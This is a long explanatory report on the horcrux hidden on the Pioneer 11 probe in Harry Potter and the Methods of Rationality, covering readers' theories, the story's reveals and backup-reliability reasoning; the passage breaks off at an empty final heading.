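# The Pioneer 11 horcrux in Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality as a study in self-preservation

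## The novel, the space probe and what readers guessed, 2010–2014

*Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* is Harry Potter fan fiction by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and human reasoning. He published it free online as a serial between 28 February 2010 and 14 March 2015, in 122 chapters totalling more than 660,000 words. It covers Harry's first year at Hogwarts, the school of magic in J. K. Rowling's books, but in this version his aunt has married an Oxford professor and the couple have brought him up on science. Yudkowsky planted mysteries that an attentive reader could solve before the characters did, and readers gathered on his community blog, LessWrong, to try. Much of the guessing concerned Professor Quirrell, who teaches Harry to fight and is the dark wizard Lord Voldemort in disguise. According to TV Tropes, a reader-written catalogue of storytelling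 devices, the audience is supposed to know this already, but how Voldemort survived stays unclear for most of the story. In 2012, however, a commenter in *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality discussion thread, part 16* reported that Yudkowsky was puzzled by how long many readers took to see through the disguise.

Voldemort survives because he has tied his mind to a large number of hidden objects. One of them is a metal plaque on Pioneer 11, an American space probe that is leaving the Solar System. Yudkowsky hinted at this in chapters 20 and 46 and revealed it in chapter 108, in February 2015. In the years between, readers treated the puzzle as an engineering problem and asked how someone with magic should go about living forever.

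### Rowling's horcruxes

A horcrux is an object, made through a murder, that preserves some part or copy of its maker after the maker's body dies. In Rowling's version, murder tears the killer's soul, and a spell puts the torn piece into an object. As long as the object stays intact, the killer cannot fully die, though he may linger as something much less than a man until he finds a new body.

Rowling's Voldemort wanted to split his soul into seven pieces because he thought seven was the most powerful magical number. He needed six horcruxes, since one piece would stay in his body. He was vain about what he used. Three were treasures of the founders of Hogwarts (Slytherin's locket, Hufflepuff's cup and Ravenclaw's diadem), and the others were a family ring, his school diary and his snake. He was also sentimental about places, and left the ring in the ruins of his mother's family home and the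 locket in a cave he had known as a boy.

The objects had strong protections, including a basin of poison over the locket. But Dumbledore, the headmaster of Hogwarts, could work out what to look for by studying Voldemort's life, and Harry could finish the search after him. Engineers call this weakness common-cause failure, in which a single event defeats several backups at once, so adding more does not help. Voldemort had six backups, but he had chosen nearly all of them out of the same pride, so anyone who understood that pride could begin to list them.

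### Pioneer 11 and its plaque

Pioneer 11 is a real spacecraft. It weighed 258.5 kilograms at launch and left Cape Canaveral on 6 April 1973, according to NASA's *Pioneer 11* page. It flew past Jupiter in December 1974, used the planet's gravity to swing back across the Solar System, and in September 1979 became the first craft to pass Saturn. It has been heading out of the Solar System since then, and in almost four million years it will pass near a star in the constellation Aquila.

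Pioneer 11 and Pioneer 10 each carry a small golden plaque for any other spacefarers who might find them. NASA credits the design to Carl Sagan, Frank Drake and Linda Salzman Sagan. The plaque shows a man and a woman, and the Sun's position in the galaxy.

Pioneer 11 is an attractive hiding place because nobody is going to retrieve it, but readers noticed a drawback in that its route is public knowledge.

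### The stars in the classroom

The clue in chapter 20 comes in a conversation after class, near the start of the school year. Quirrell loses his temper when Harry tells him that he means to become a scientist. "Muggles", people without magic, have invented nuclear weapons, and Quirrell is sure they will end everything one day. The only science he approves of is space travel, which might have let wizards leave the planet first.

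Quirrell then swears Harry to secrecy and casts a spell on the room. The walls, ceiling and floor vanish, apart from a small circle of marble under Harry's feet, and they stand among stars that do not flicker. Harry sees no Earth, Moon or Sun that he recognises. He asks whether they are in space. Quirrell says no, but adds that "it is a true image." He says he should perhaps have been in some far-off place, and wonders what he would dream about if he slept for a very long time on the way there. The spell takes him a great deal of effort to cast and less to maintain, so he usually holds it as long as he can.

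Harry brings up the Pioneer plaques, and Quirrell, grinning, decides to break his own rule against bragging. He says he had not heard of Pioneer 10 until after its launch, but when he learned that Pioneer 11 would also leave the Solar System for good, he sneaked into NASA and put a spell on the plaque to make it last much longer.

Harry is delighted, but within a minute he becomes suspicious. He asks whether Quirrell added any information to the plaque, and suggests ways to do so without adding mass. Quirrell might have turned an existing part into a portrait of himself, since talking wizard portraits seem to store about as much information as a human brain. Or he might have found a volunteer who was already dying, smuggled them into NASA, and made sure their ghost ended up in the plaque. Quirrell sharply cuts him off, saying that the Ministry would class any spell requiring a human death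 as Dark Arts and that students should not talk about such things, and Harry notices that he has neither confirmed nor denied it.

Readers who knew Rowling's books could go further than Harry and recognise a horcrux, which also combines a death, an object and a mind lodged in the object, although the mind is the killer's. Harry's two suggestions, a ghost and a portrait, also point to different kinds of survival. A ghost, taken at face value, has continuity of self, meaning that the dead person's own mind carries on. A portrait is a copy made earlier, and could outlast its subject by centuries without helping the subject at all. Harry leaned towards a copy when he returned to the question in chapter 39, wondering whether Voldemort had loaded a complete record of his brain into some device in advance. Many readers likewise compared the novel's horcruxes to uploads (minds stored as data) more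 than to torn souls.

Readers also guessed that if the plaque held part of Voldemort, the "true image" of the stars could be the view from the probe.

### Five places to lose something for ever

In chapter 46, Harry has just destroyed a Dementor, which he has come to understand as a shadow of death. Quirrell asks what Harry would have done if the spell had failed. Harry says he would have encased the Dementor in metal with a high melting point, probably tungsten, and dropped it into a volcano, hoping it would end up in the Earth's mantle. Quirrell remarks, with an odd smile, that he should have thought of that himself. Then he asks where Harry would put something that nobody must ever find again.

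Harry gives him five answers:

- the molten core of the planet;
- solid rock a kilometre down, at a random spot, with no trace leading to it;
- the Mariana Trench, or some less obvious ocean trench picked at random;
- the stratosphere, if the object could be made buoyant and invisible;
- space, which he thinks ideal, with a cloak against detection and a randomly varying acceleration to carry the object out of the Solar System.

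Harry adds that you would then erase your own memory of the exact spot. Quirrell laughs, asks why Harry chose those five, and says there is a pattern to them, "something of a riddle".

The pattern is the four old elements, fire, earth, water and air, with void as the fifth. There is also a pun on Voldemort's birth name, Tom Riddle. The clue is a generous one, because a man whom readers already suspect of having enchanted a space probe asks where to hide a thing for ever and finds the answers funny.

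Some readers also suspected that there was some of Voldemort in Harry, since he had come up with Voldemort's own list unprompted. One commenter offered a more innocent explanation. A foolish villain relies on his enemy not thinking of his hiding place, while a very clever one assumes the enemy will think of everything and picks the places that are hardest to search even when the enemy knows the list. There may be only a few such places, in which case any two sufficiently clever people will name the same ones. On that view, the match shows only that Harry reasons well.

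The same commenter proposed an improvement to Harry's plan. Harry would choose a hiding place and then forget it, but magic might be able to restore an erased memory, so it would be safer never to know the location. In the commenter's design, a machine randomly picks the type of hiding place for each horcrux and the exact location or trajectory, then sends the object off unseen. The owner then destroys the machine and its surroundings and erases his memory of the odds he gave the machine.

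Another participant objected that choosing randomly among the types was a mistake. If an enemy learns how to find one horcrux in an ocean trench, the others in ocean trenches are also in danger, because the chances of discovery are not independent. The owner should therefore spread them over as many types of place as he can. This is the common-cause problem again, and it seems to me the best point in these discussions, since it explains why Quirrell might use five elements when space alone is the safest of them. A third reader proposed a compromise in which each further horcrux of a given type would be much less likely but still possible, because otherwise a pursuer who had found six could deduce where to look for the seventh.

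The plaque is poorly hidden by Harry's own specification, because it has no cloak and no random acceleration. One reader complained that everybody knew the chosen probe's telemetry. That reader wanted every horcrux off the planet, whether in the Sun, in the ice moons of the giant planets or on random paths outward. Only Pioneer 11's distance and speed protect the plaque, and only until somebody builds or conjures a faster ship.

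### One horcrux or hundreds

Some readers thought that Voldemort needed no other horcruxes if the plaque was out of reach. In Rowling's books each horcrux damages the soul further, so a person with one that nobody can touch has good reason not to make more.

The opposing argument began from the same uncertainty about how much harm making a horcrux did. If it did no serious harm, a rational Voldemort should have made tens, hundreds or thousands, rather than stopping at seven out of superstition. He should have put one on every device that Muggles launched into space if he could manage it. The disagreement therefore depended on whether making a horcrux split the soul, leaving less of it each time, or copied the mind, which need not take anything from the original.

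One reader argued that the five hiding places could serve as a riddle about the rest only if there were more than five horcruxes. In chapter 53, Quirrell, in the form of a snake, warns Harry that he himself would be worth fearing even if he were starved and "nine-tenths dead". The same reader wondered whether the fraction hinted at the number of Quirrell's horcruxes, which was a stretch. In 2013 readers thought they had found another site. In *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality discussion thread, part 24*, on chapter 95, one of them took a remark of Quirrell's as an allusion to an eruption of Etna and, with Pioneer in mind, guessed that he had put a horcrux in the volcano. But Quirrell had spoken of folly, an odd word for one of the best hiding places available, and he had nothing to gain by raising the subject in front of Harry.

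Other readers worried less about the number than about whether such horcruxes would work. They wondered whether a horcrux was a backup copy or the place where its owner would reappear. Someone who reappeared inside a volcano, or alone on a probe between the stars, might regret surviving. One commenter advised researching this thoroughly before hiding anything, and the answer in chapter 108 would depend on a similar question.

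### Six light-hours

The most elaborate theory was about why Quirrell was dying. He grows weaker over the school year and spends more time in a stupor that readers called "zombie mode". One reader suggested that he might be synchronising his mind with his horcruxes during these periods, and that this became harder as Pioneer 11 moved farther away.

Readers combined this with the novel's rule about time travel. Devices called Time-Turners take a person back a few hours, but no chain of them can send information back more than six. A reader's post, *Gedankenexperiment*, describes an official who goes back N hours and tells Dumbledore something about the future, after which Dumbledore can go back no more than 6 − N hours. If a soul is information, and the limit on time implies a matching limit on distance, Voldemort would lose touch with the plaque once it was more than six light-hours away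 (the distance light travels in six hours). If that happened during 1991–92, Harry's first year, it would explain the illness.

Anyone could check the theory. Light takes about 499 seconds to travel one astronomical unit (AU), the average distance from the Sun to the Earth. In six hours (21,600 seconds), it travels 21,600 ÷ 499, or about 43.3 AU.

In *discussion thread, part 16*, a reader started from a figure for February 2012, when sunlight took 11.9 hours to reach the probe. If the probe had moved at a steady speed since its launch in 1973, it would have passed six light-hours in late 1992, close to the school year. Another reader pointed out that Pioneer 11 had spent its first six years getting to Jupiter and back across to Saturn, so it was nearer in 1992 than the average speed suggested. Using some trigonometry, this reader estimated that the probe passed six light-hours between 1995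 and 1997.

NASA's figures support the correction. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's page *Pioneer 11* puts the probe 2.8 billion miles from Earth when it crossed Neptune's orbit in February 1990. *Future operations of Pioneer 10 and 11* (Dyal, 1993) gives its distance from the Sun as 35 AU. The probe was 44.1 AU from Earth at the last contact from NASA's Ames Research Center, on 30 September 1995.

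| Date | Distance | Light's travel time, one way | Source of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1990 | 30.1 AU from the Earth | 4.2 hours | *Pioneer 11* |
| School year 1991–92 | about 34 to 36 AU | 4.7 to 5.0 hours | interpolation between 1990 and 1995 |
| Published June 1993 | 35 AU from the Sun | 4.9 hours | Dyal |
| 30 September 1995 | 44.1 AU from the Earth | 6.1 hours | NASA |

During Harry's first year the probe was at least seven AU short of the line and needed about three more years to reach it. The Earth's motion around the Sun changes the distance by up to two AU over a year, which is too little to make up the difference. The theory's supporters had already conceded that it made sense only if the date fell within the school year.

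A limit of six light-hours also raised a problem in relativity. Observers who move differently disagree about the distance between two events, so the limit has to specify whose measurement counts. Yudkowsky said in the discussion that he would not give magic a privileged frame of reference, or treat hours as a naturally meaningful unit. A reader proposed using the separation on which all observers agree, but then found a way around the new limit. If Harry goes back one hour and sends out a flash of light, the flash is one light-hour away by the time he set off, and 1 + *t* light-hours away *t* hours later. The separation between his departure and that later event is √((1 + *t*)² − *t*²), or √(2*t* + 1), which reaches six when *t* is 17.5 hours. After that, the rule would have to stop an ordinary beam of light.

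Readers raised simpler objections based on the story. Quirrell is alert while he shows Harry the stars, and even notices Dumbledore coming, so looking out from the probe cannot be what puts him into a stupor. Yudkowsky had also made this Voldemort cleverer than Rowling's, and a horcrux that failed because its owner had forgotten about distance would have undercut that.

Distance could still have had a milder effect, delaying Voldemort's return. If news of his death had to travel to the plaque and back at the speed of light, he would wait between nine and ten hours in 1992 before he returned as a spirit. He would not need to wait if the plaque sent out a constant signal instead.

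### The recorded predictions

Some readers wrote their guesses down so they could score them later. *Methods of Rationality predictions*, a page on the writer Gwern's website, collects well over a hundred from LessWrong, TV Tropes and PredictionBook, a site for recording forecasts. The predictions include that Voldemort has more than seven horcruxes, that five horcruxes are in the places Harry named in chapter 46, and that Voldemort possesses the original Quirrell, as he does in Rowling's first book.

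These readers were right on the main points. Voldemort had made far more than seven horcruxes, had hidden them where nobody would come across them, and was living in another man's body. The list is only moderately impressive, because it also has Quirrell as a damaged early backup of Voldemort, as a blend of two personalities, and as the killer who took over Voldemort's role, and one of so many candidates was likely to be correct. The guesses about hiding places are more impressive, since readers drew them from two short conversations more than four years before the answer appeared.

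Readers were less accurate about the ending. One prediction was that Harry would plan or permit the destruction of every horcrux except the one on Pioneer 11, leaving Voldemort to wander the cosmos forever. In the chapters published in March 2015, Harry found a way to defeat Voldemort but left the horcruxes where they were.

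## How the horcrux scheme works and why it first failed, February 2015

At the end of HPMOR's *Chapter 107*, Yudkowsky told readers who still disagreed about Quirrell's secrets to place their bets before chapter 108, due on 20 February 2015. By this point, Quirrell has admitted that he is Voldemort and is leading Harry at gunpoint through guarded rooms at Hogwarts, towards a magical stone that can bring back Harry's dead friend Hermione. They have to wait in one room for a potion to brew, and Voldemort answers Harry's questions in the meantime. Both speak Parseltongue, the language of snakes, in which nobody can lie.

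### The old spell

Quirrell had already explained the traditional horcrux spell in chapter 102, while he lay ill. It works in three steps:

1. The caster commits a murder. A wizard's death releases a burst of magic, which can leave a ghost behind.
2. The spell channels this burst through the caster, so that it produces a ghost of the killer instead of the victim, and stores that ghost in an object.
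3. Somebody later picks up the object, which imprints the caster's memories on them.

But the memories stop on the day of the murder. If a wizard makes a horcrux at twenty and dies at fifty, the person who picks it up receives the mind of a twenty-year-old. The later thirty years of memories are lost, and the fifty-year-old does not wake up anywhere. Harry notices this at once, and Quirrell agrees that the real self is lost. In this report's terms, the old spell provides a copy without continuity of self.

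It also has two lesser defects. The copied personality mixes with the victim's, and the copy comes back weaker because an ancient restriction called the Interdict of Merlin lets the most powerful spells pass only from one living mind to another, and the object is not alive.

Some readers saw that this explanation was incomplete. In *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality discussion thread, February 2015* (2015), which covered chapters 105 to 107, one pointed out that an enemy can kill any number of copies, so either Quirrell had misdescribed horcruxes or something else was protecting him. Copying also didn't explain how he could possess bodies as a spirit or look out from a space probe. Quirrell's description was accurate, but Voldemort no longer relied on that spell to survive.

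### The improved spell

Horcrux 2.0 still needs a murder and an object, but it links the horcruxes to Voldemort and to one another. One reader discussing chapter 108 in *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality discussion thread, February 2015* (2015) wrote that each object still holds an imprint of his mind, but the imprints stay up to date. He can also think and perceive through the objects, which is how he sees the stars from Pioneer 11.

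He also planned a better way to return. The old spell would have made him wait for somebody to handle the object, but the new one was supposed to let his spirit float free of the horcruxes and take over anyone who consented or was too weak to refuse. A wizard as strong as Dumbledore would therefore be protected.

Voldemort made 107 of these horcruxes before he stopped counting, and each one required a murder. Readers who had expected him to mass-produce them were close. Nothing in his account supports the legend that each one tore away part of its maker's soul. He hid them where he thought nobody would ever find them, and the Pioneer plaque was the most extreme case.

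Readers were already using the name "Horcrux 2.0" before chapter 108 appeared, and one of them remarked at the time that the phrase did not appear in the story. In chapter 115 of *hpmor*, a copy of the novel's later chapters, Harry uses the term "advanced horcruxes".

Voldemort claims to have invented the spell, but one reader noticed that he says so only in ordinary speech, where he can lie. The new spell resembles the old legends more closely than the traditional one does, so some readers suspected that he had rediscovered a lost original. One put the probability at 70%.

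### Nine years without a body

The scheme had its first real trial on 31 October 1981, when Voldemort went to the Potters' house. He killed Harry's mother and used her death to cast the old spell on Harry, intending to imprint a copy of his mind on the baby, not to kill him. But Voldemort's magic and Harry's reacted violently. Voldemort took most of the effect because he was casting the spell, and it destroyed his body. According to chapter 115, the last thing to pass into Harry's brain was Voldemort's horror as the reaction ran out of control.

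Horcrux 2.0 kept Voldemort in existence. He remained conscious and could see the stars from the probe, but his spirit could not leave the horcruxes. Like the old spell, the new one required a victim to touch a horcrux, and he had put them where nobody would.

He stayed like that for some nine years, through the last years of the Cold War, unable to do anything about the nuclear war he dreaded. One reader was surprised to learn that he had played no part in the events of September 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged a warning of American missiles to be false.

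Voldemort got out because he had hidden his early horcruxes less carefully. Quirinus Quirrell found one of them, and Voldemort took over his body. The original Quirrell may not have disappeared completely. Yudkowsky said on Reddit that an intermittent error on a magical map of Hogwarts came from Voldemort's intermittent control of the body. This suggested to one reader that the professor's stupors, or "zombie mode", were what was left of Quirrell, which is a simpler explanation than the theory about six light-hours.

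The last piece of Voldemort's horcrux system was the Resurrection Stone, a legendary object connected with calling back the dead. Harry unwittingly revealed its identity to Quirrell during the school year. Once Voldemort added it, his spirit could at last fly freely. In chapter 107 he tells Harry, in Parseltongue, that if Dementors come too close he will abandon his body, and that this time he will return swiftly.

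### The missing test

Voldemort had staked his life on a spell he had never seen work. A single trial would have shown him that the spirit could not leave the object. Harry tells him he should have made horcruxes for his friends and learned from what happened to them.

Readers quickly objected that giving a friend a horcrux tests nothing until the friend dies. They suggested that Voldemort could have chosen friends who led dangerous lives, or one who was about to die anyway and had little to lose. They also suggested a less scrupulous test that would have suited him better, in which he would force a prisoner to make a horcrux, kill the prisoner, give the object to a second victim and see who woke up. He would then kill the second victim and destroy the horcrux, because a successful test would otherwise leave him with an enemy who could not die.

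According to Harry, Voldemort had not made a horcrux for somebody else because doing so looks too much like sharing a powerful secret or doing a kindness, and his mind avoids both. Voldemort accepts this explanation. One reader found it hard to reconcile with his wish to be a teacher, which should have made it easy for him to imagine passing on a spell. But he loses little by teaching students to fight, whereas teaching this spell would give away his greatest advantage.

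He may have learned from the conversation. A few chapters later he revives Hermione and gives her some of the powers of a unicorn and a troll. In *harry potter and the methods of rationality discussion 32*, a reader suggested that he was testing on her what he wanted to do to himself.

### Why more horcruxes did not help

Extra horcruxes gave no protection against the flaw in the spell, because they all shared it. This is common-cause failure, and some invented figures show how large the effect can be.

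Suppose Voldemort has five backups, and each has a 10% chance of being lost over some period. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all five is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.00001. Now add a 1% chance of a single event that destroys all five. The total risk becomes 0.01 + (0.99 × 0.00001), or about 0.01, which is about a thousand times higher. Nearly all of that risk comes from the shared event.

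| Illustrative arrangement | Chance of losing everything |
|---|---|
| Five independent backups | 0.00001 |
| Five backups and a 1% shared event | about 0.01 |
| 107 backups and the same shared event | about 0.01 |
| Five backups with the shared event, plus a sixth that it cannot reach | about 0.001 |

In the last row, the sixth backup also has a 10% chance of being lost, but adding it reduces the risk by a factor of ten. Adding a hundred more backups exposed to the shared event could not reduce it that much.

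This is the best argument for Pioneer 11, and it supports the reader who wanted the horcruxes spread over different types of places. A search by Dumbledore, an earthquake or a disaster that wrecked the planet could threaten several sites on Earth, but not a probe beyond the orbit of Neptune. The probe faces its own dangers, such as a collision with a small piece of rock, but they are independent of the dangers to an object in an ocean trench.

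But distance does not remove every shared cause of failure. A mistake in the spell affects the plaque as much as a horcrux in London. The links are also a danger because they carry whatever happens to the mind. Harry realises in chapter 115 that if Voldemort went permanently insane, two hundred horcruxes would only "echo the same damaged mind".

Voldemort also needs living people whose bodies he can use. Nuclear war might leave a horcrux deep in solid rock untouched, but it could kill everyone who might have picked it up. The plaque would still preserve Voldemort, but he would have nobody to return to, so the probe only partly protects him from the danger he talked about most.

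### Hiding a horcrux where someone can find it

Voldemort had considered what his enemies might do but forgotten that he would need help. As long as a horcrux works by touch, anything that keeps enemies away from it also keeps away the next host. The diary horcrux in Rowling's books has the opposite problem, since it is easy to reach. It takes hold of a schoolgirl because she can pick it up and write in it, and Harry can destroy it largely because he can get hold of it too.

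Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 106 of his horcruxes are so well hidden that each has a one-in-a-million chance of being touched in ten years. Together they give him about one chance in 9,400 of getting out. A single early horcrux with a one-in-a-hundred chance of being touched gives him more than ninety times the chance that the other 106 do together. So although he had spent years making his position safer, almost all of his chance of returning came from a horcrux that he would have considered badly hidden.

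Readers enjoyed working out where Voldemort should have put his horcruxes. Coins were an early suggestion, since people pass them from hand to hand, but coins go out of circulation, and someone would notice a fifty-pence piece that didn't melt. Others proposed wedding rings, handrails and the door handles of the Ministry of Magic. One reader preferred the doorknob of the men's room in St Paul's Cathedral because the building would remain in place, but another noted that redecorating could still lead to Voldemort's downfall.

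Because the horcruxes are linked, they can do different jobs, so the sensible design would mix the two kinds. The plaque can keep Voldemort in existence if he loses everything on Earth, and a few ordinary objects in busy places can give him a way back. Voldemort seems to have reached the same conclusion, since readers of chapter 108 understood that he had later turned random rocks into horcruxes for people to stumble on.

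The Resurrection Stone largely removes the conflict. It lets Voldemort's spirit travel freely, so nobody needs to touch his horcruxes and they can be as remote as he likes. But if that freedom depends on the Stone remaining intact, he now relies on one irreplaceable object instead of many hidden ones.

### Survival or copying

Readers agreed that the old spell only made copies, but they disagreed about whether Horcrux 2.0 did something different or just made copies more often.

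Those who thought the horcrux copied the mind began with evidence that the mind depends on the brain. Torture has driven Neville Longbottom's parents permanently insane, and memory charms can cause lasting damage. Both are easier to understand if the mind is something the brain does than if it is a separate soul. Magic doesn't need souls to store a mind, either. The gestures and words of a spell are far too simple to specify its results, so some hidden system must already be interpreting what wizards want, and a system that can read minds could presumably also store them. The novel hints that the lost civilisation of Atlantis invented magic.

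The best reply to the view that the horcrux is only a backup is that Voldemort was awake. A backup does nothing until somebody restores it, and it can be restored twice. Voldemort spent nine years thinking while attached to a metal plate, which has no parts that could run a mind. He remembers those years, and nobody has seen two competing versions of him. Similarly, the journalist Rita Skeeter can turn into a beetle and still think like a human being, although no beetle's brain could hold her mind. Brain damage might harm the connection between mind and body rather than the mind itself.

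Supporters of copying responded to the point about the nine years by saying that if the copies update continuously, there is never an old version to go back to, and the result will look like one uninterrupted mind. They added that the argument from Horcrux 2.0 could show at most that Voldemort had a soul, since nobody else had cast the spell.

This left two versions of the soul theory. In one, everybody has a soul that needs an anchor in the world. The living body is the first anchor, and each horcrux adds another. In the other, people normally have no soul and the spell creates one. Harry seems to favour the second by chapter 115, where he thinks of "the soul he'd created for himself". But Harry is guessing, and Voldemort is hardly more certain. When Harry asks Voldemort in chapter 107 if he is a disembodied soul, Voldemort avoids the question, then says it is "not impossible" that a Dementor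 would treat him as one. Even in Parseltongue, he says only that he *thinks* Dementors cannot destroy him.

Harry is the clearest example of copying without survival. Voldemort imprinted his mind on Harry in 1981, and the Hogwarts map labels both of them Tom Riddle. One reader gave a 60% probability that the horcruxes would treat Harry as Riddle and update from him when he died. In chapter 114, Voldemort says that the horcruxes are not linked to Harry and that he would know if they were. The two have lived separate lives since the imprint, and neither expects to survive as the other.

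Voldemort's horcruxes never produce a split of this kind, so the evidence fits either a soul or constant copying. The strongest argument for a soul is that he was conscious in the plaque, but a copy running there would also be conscious and remember being Voldemort.

The probe's distance from Earth, nearly five light-hours in 1991–92, suggests one way to tell the theories apart. If updates travelled at the speed of light and Voldemort lost his body and every horcrux on Earth at once, the mind in the plaque would at first have no memory of his last few hours, until the final updates arrived, whereas a soul that moved to the plaque at the moment of death would remember dying.

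## How Voldemort is defeated without being killed, March 2015

Readers could see from the explanation of Horcrux 2.0 in chapter 108 that killing Voldemort would only move him to somebody else's body, and that his enemies would not know whose.

Readers of the chapter suggested several ways around this. One was to attack the whole network through a single horcrux. An attacker would need to find only one of the hundred or so objects, but would also need a kind of damage that could spread through the links.

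Another reader proposed destroying every horcrux on Earth and then killing Voldemort, which would leave him on Pioneer 11. In 10,000 years a wiser civilisation could collect the probe and cure him. Pioneer 11 moved away at about 2.5 AU a year between 1990 and 1995, so by then it would be some 25,000 AU out, or nearly five months away at the speed of light. The harder part would be finding all the other horcruxes first, including the Resurrection Stone, because otherwise his spirit might fly back to Earth from the plaque.

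The same reader also suggested more simply that Harry could disable Voldemort without killing him, by putting him in a magical prison or a coma, or by turning him permanently into a stone. The reader thought this so obvious that Voldemort should have expected it too. Less than two weeks later, Harry turned him into an emerald.

### Dumbledore's trap

Dumbledore also planned to get rid of Voldemort without killing him. The guarded rooms at Hogwarts end at a magical mirror, where Voldemort has to retrieve the Philosopher's Stone. The Stone makes magical transformations permanent. In chapter 110 Dumbledore tries to use the mirror to seal Voldemort outside time, but Voldemort has brought Harry as a hostage, and Dumbledore takes Harry's place in the trap. In a 2025 interview, *HPMOR: The (Probably) Untold Lore*, Yudkowsky describes Dumbledore as "snapped out of time, sealed inside the mirror".

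An ordinary prison would not have worked because, as one reader objected, Voldemort could escape by killing himself. A captor would have to act before he could do so and then keep him alive. The mirror seems to meet both requirements. Trapped outside time, Voldemort could not kill himself, and since he would not be dead, the horcruxes would not bring him back. The trap failed because Dumbledore would not sacrifice Harry to it.

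In the chapter 112 thread of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality discussion thread, February 2015*, one reader complained that Dumbledore had not even wondered whether Voldemort was possessing Quirrell. The same reader gave an 80% probability that Voldemort would not be dead by the end of the story.

### The final exam

By the end of chapter 113, Voldemort has a new body and the Philosopher's Stone, and has brought Hermione back to life. He has made Harry swear a magically binding vow not to destroy the world, and now plans to kill him, because of a prophecy that Harry will tear apart the stars. Harry stands naked in a graveyard with only his wand, facing Voldemort and 36 of his masked followers, the Death Eaters.

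Yudkowsky stopped there and set his readers a "final exam". They had 60 hours, until 12:01 a.m. Pacific time on 3 March 2015, to find a way for Harry to avoid immediate death. If nobody posted a workable answer, the novel would get a shorter and sadder ending. He set these conditions:

- Harry must save himself, because everyone who might help thinks he is at a Quidditch match.
- He can use only abilities that the story has already shown.
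- The Death Eaters will fire if he raises his wand or speaks anything except Parseltongue, in which he cannot lie.
- Nobody can persuade Voldemort to be good.
- Harry cannot use his Time-Turner if he would need help from the future to reach it.

Readers could still have Harry talk his way out if they worked out what he would say. One reader had Harry warn Voldemort that the Dementors would eventually hunt him down, and offer to spend his own life destroying them. The offer cleverly appealed to Voldemort's fear of death, but another reader pointed out that Voldemort could still refuse.

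In *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality full review*, the pseudonymous blogger su3su2u1 suggested making Voldemort doubt that he had ever left the mirror. Everything had gone his way since he looked into it, so the mirror might be showing him what he wanted. He could test this only by failing to get something he wanted, and he wanted Harry's death most.

Harry talks only to gain time. He has discovered how to transform part of an object, which Voldemort does not know is possible, and he can do it without speaking or moving his wand. He draws a very fine thread from the tip of his wand and loops it around the Death Eaters' necks, then puts two more threads around Voldemort's wrists. He turns the threads into carbon nanotubes and shrinks them, killing all the Death Eaters and cutting off Voldemort's hands. He then hits Voldemort with a stunning spell that turns in mid-air to follow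 him.

While Harry is making the threads, he tells Voldemort that he could cause an enormous explosion almost at once. It would destroy Voldemort's new body, kill all his servants, and scatter the Stone "to who knows where". Harry asks what Voldemort will offer him to prevent it. The horcruxes would survive, but they could not give Voldemort back what he lost.

### The complaint about the wand

Many readers thought Yudkowsky had made Voldemort careless so that Harry could win. In *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality discussion thread, March 2015* (2015), which covers chapters 114 and 115, one reader listed a dozen better precautions and said the list had taken 15 to 20 minutes. Voldemort could have taken Harry's wand, paralysed him, blinded him or made him use up his magic on harmless spells. He could also have kept a horcrux and a tied-up victim nearby, so he could return immediately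 if Harry killed him.

The usual reply was that this was hindsight. Voldemort needed Harry to hold the wand for the vow, and knew of no spell that Harry could cast with it while silent and still. Voldemort himself could not safely use magic on Harry, so each extra precaution would have taken a Death Eater away from guard duty. The reader who made this argument added that Voldemort had been cautious enough to make a 107th horcrux, so he would naturally value a 36th guard.

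But Voldemort did know that Harry could end a transformation in silence, because he had taught him how. The glasses Harry was still wearing could have been a weapon in disguise. Voldemort was also about to kill Harry because he feared powers he did not understand, and that fear was a good reason to take away the wand as soon as the vow was finished.

Yudkowsky considered rewriting chapter 113 so that most of the Death Eaters would watch for rescuers and one would paralyse Harry, leaving Harry's wand pointing at the ground. Readers objected that Harry would still have the wand. One suggested that Voldemort should tell Harry not to demonstrate a spell unless ordered, which would at least explain why Harry was holding it.

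The critics have the stronger argument. In the 2025 interview, Yudkowsky says he had to change Harry's escape from the wizard prison Azkaban because Harry would never have tried the suicidal plan in the outline. By that standard, Voldemort should have taken Harry's wand. But his mistake resembles his earlier ones, since he relies on more guards instead of disarming Harry, just as he had relied on more horcruxes instead of testing the spell.

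su3su2u1 made a broader complaint, that the rules of magic were so vague that almost any answer to the exam could have worked. Harry could just as well have made poison gas, or put antimatter under each Death Eater. This is a fair criticism of the threads, since readers had never seen Harry transform part of his own wand. It has less force against what Harry does next, because a reader had already proposed turning Voldemort into a stone.

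### The emerald

Harry still has to deal with the horcruxes. If Voldemort wakes up, he will destroy everything Harry loves, and nobody can imprison him or kill him for good. Harry first puts tourniquets on Voldemort's wrists to keep him from bleeding to death.

Harry decides that the problem is easier than it looks. He compares the horcruxes to a fence post more than a hundred metres high in the middle of a desert, which an attacker can walk round however high it is. He considers having someone torture Voldemort into permanent insanity, which the links would spread to every horcrux, but rejects this because he does not want to cause more suffering than he must.

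Harry erases Voldemort's memories of his life, except any truly happy ones that did not involve hurting people. He tries to leave Voldemort's knowledge of magic intact in case he needs it one day. He then turns the unconscious Voldemort into a small green emerald and wears it on a steel ring. Harry hopes to restore him after growing older and working out what to do with him.

Harry expects the horcruxes to do nothing, because Voldemort has not died. He has some evidence for this, since the Hogwarts wards did not register a death when he earlier turned a unicorn into a stone to smuggle it to the dying Quirrell. But he has not tested it on a horcrux, and the novel presents this only as his hope.

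Harry must also keep up the spell on the ring, even when he is asleep. In *Chapter 119*, he tells the veteran dark-wizard hunter Alastor Moody that Voldemort had too many horcruxes to destroy, and shows him the emerald. Moody breaks into a sweat and wants to add alarms and enchantments in case Harry ever lets the spell lapse. He advises Harry to live quietly and never hunt another dark wizard.

A reader in the *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality discussion thread, March 2015* thought Harry had taken too many risks. Turning Voldemort into a lifeless object might have freed his spirit, so it would have been safer to turn him into a paralysed animal, or at least to enclose the body first. The reader was glad Harry had not used the Philosopher's Stone, because a permanent emerald might no longer count as Voldemort's body and so might not hold his spirit. The earlier suggestion of turning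 him into a stone permanently carried the same risk.

The reader also worried about the missing memories. Voldemort was cruel, but he did not want the world destroyed. If an immortal spirit missing most of its memories ever got loose, nobody could predict what it might want after a thousand years.

### What the horcruxes protected

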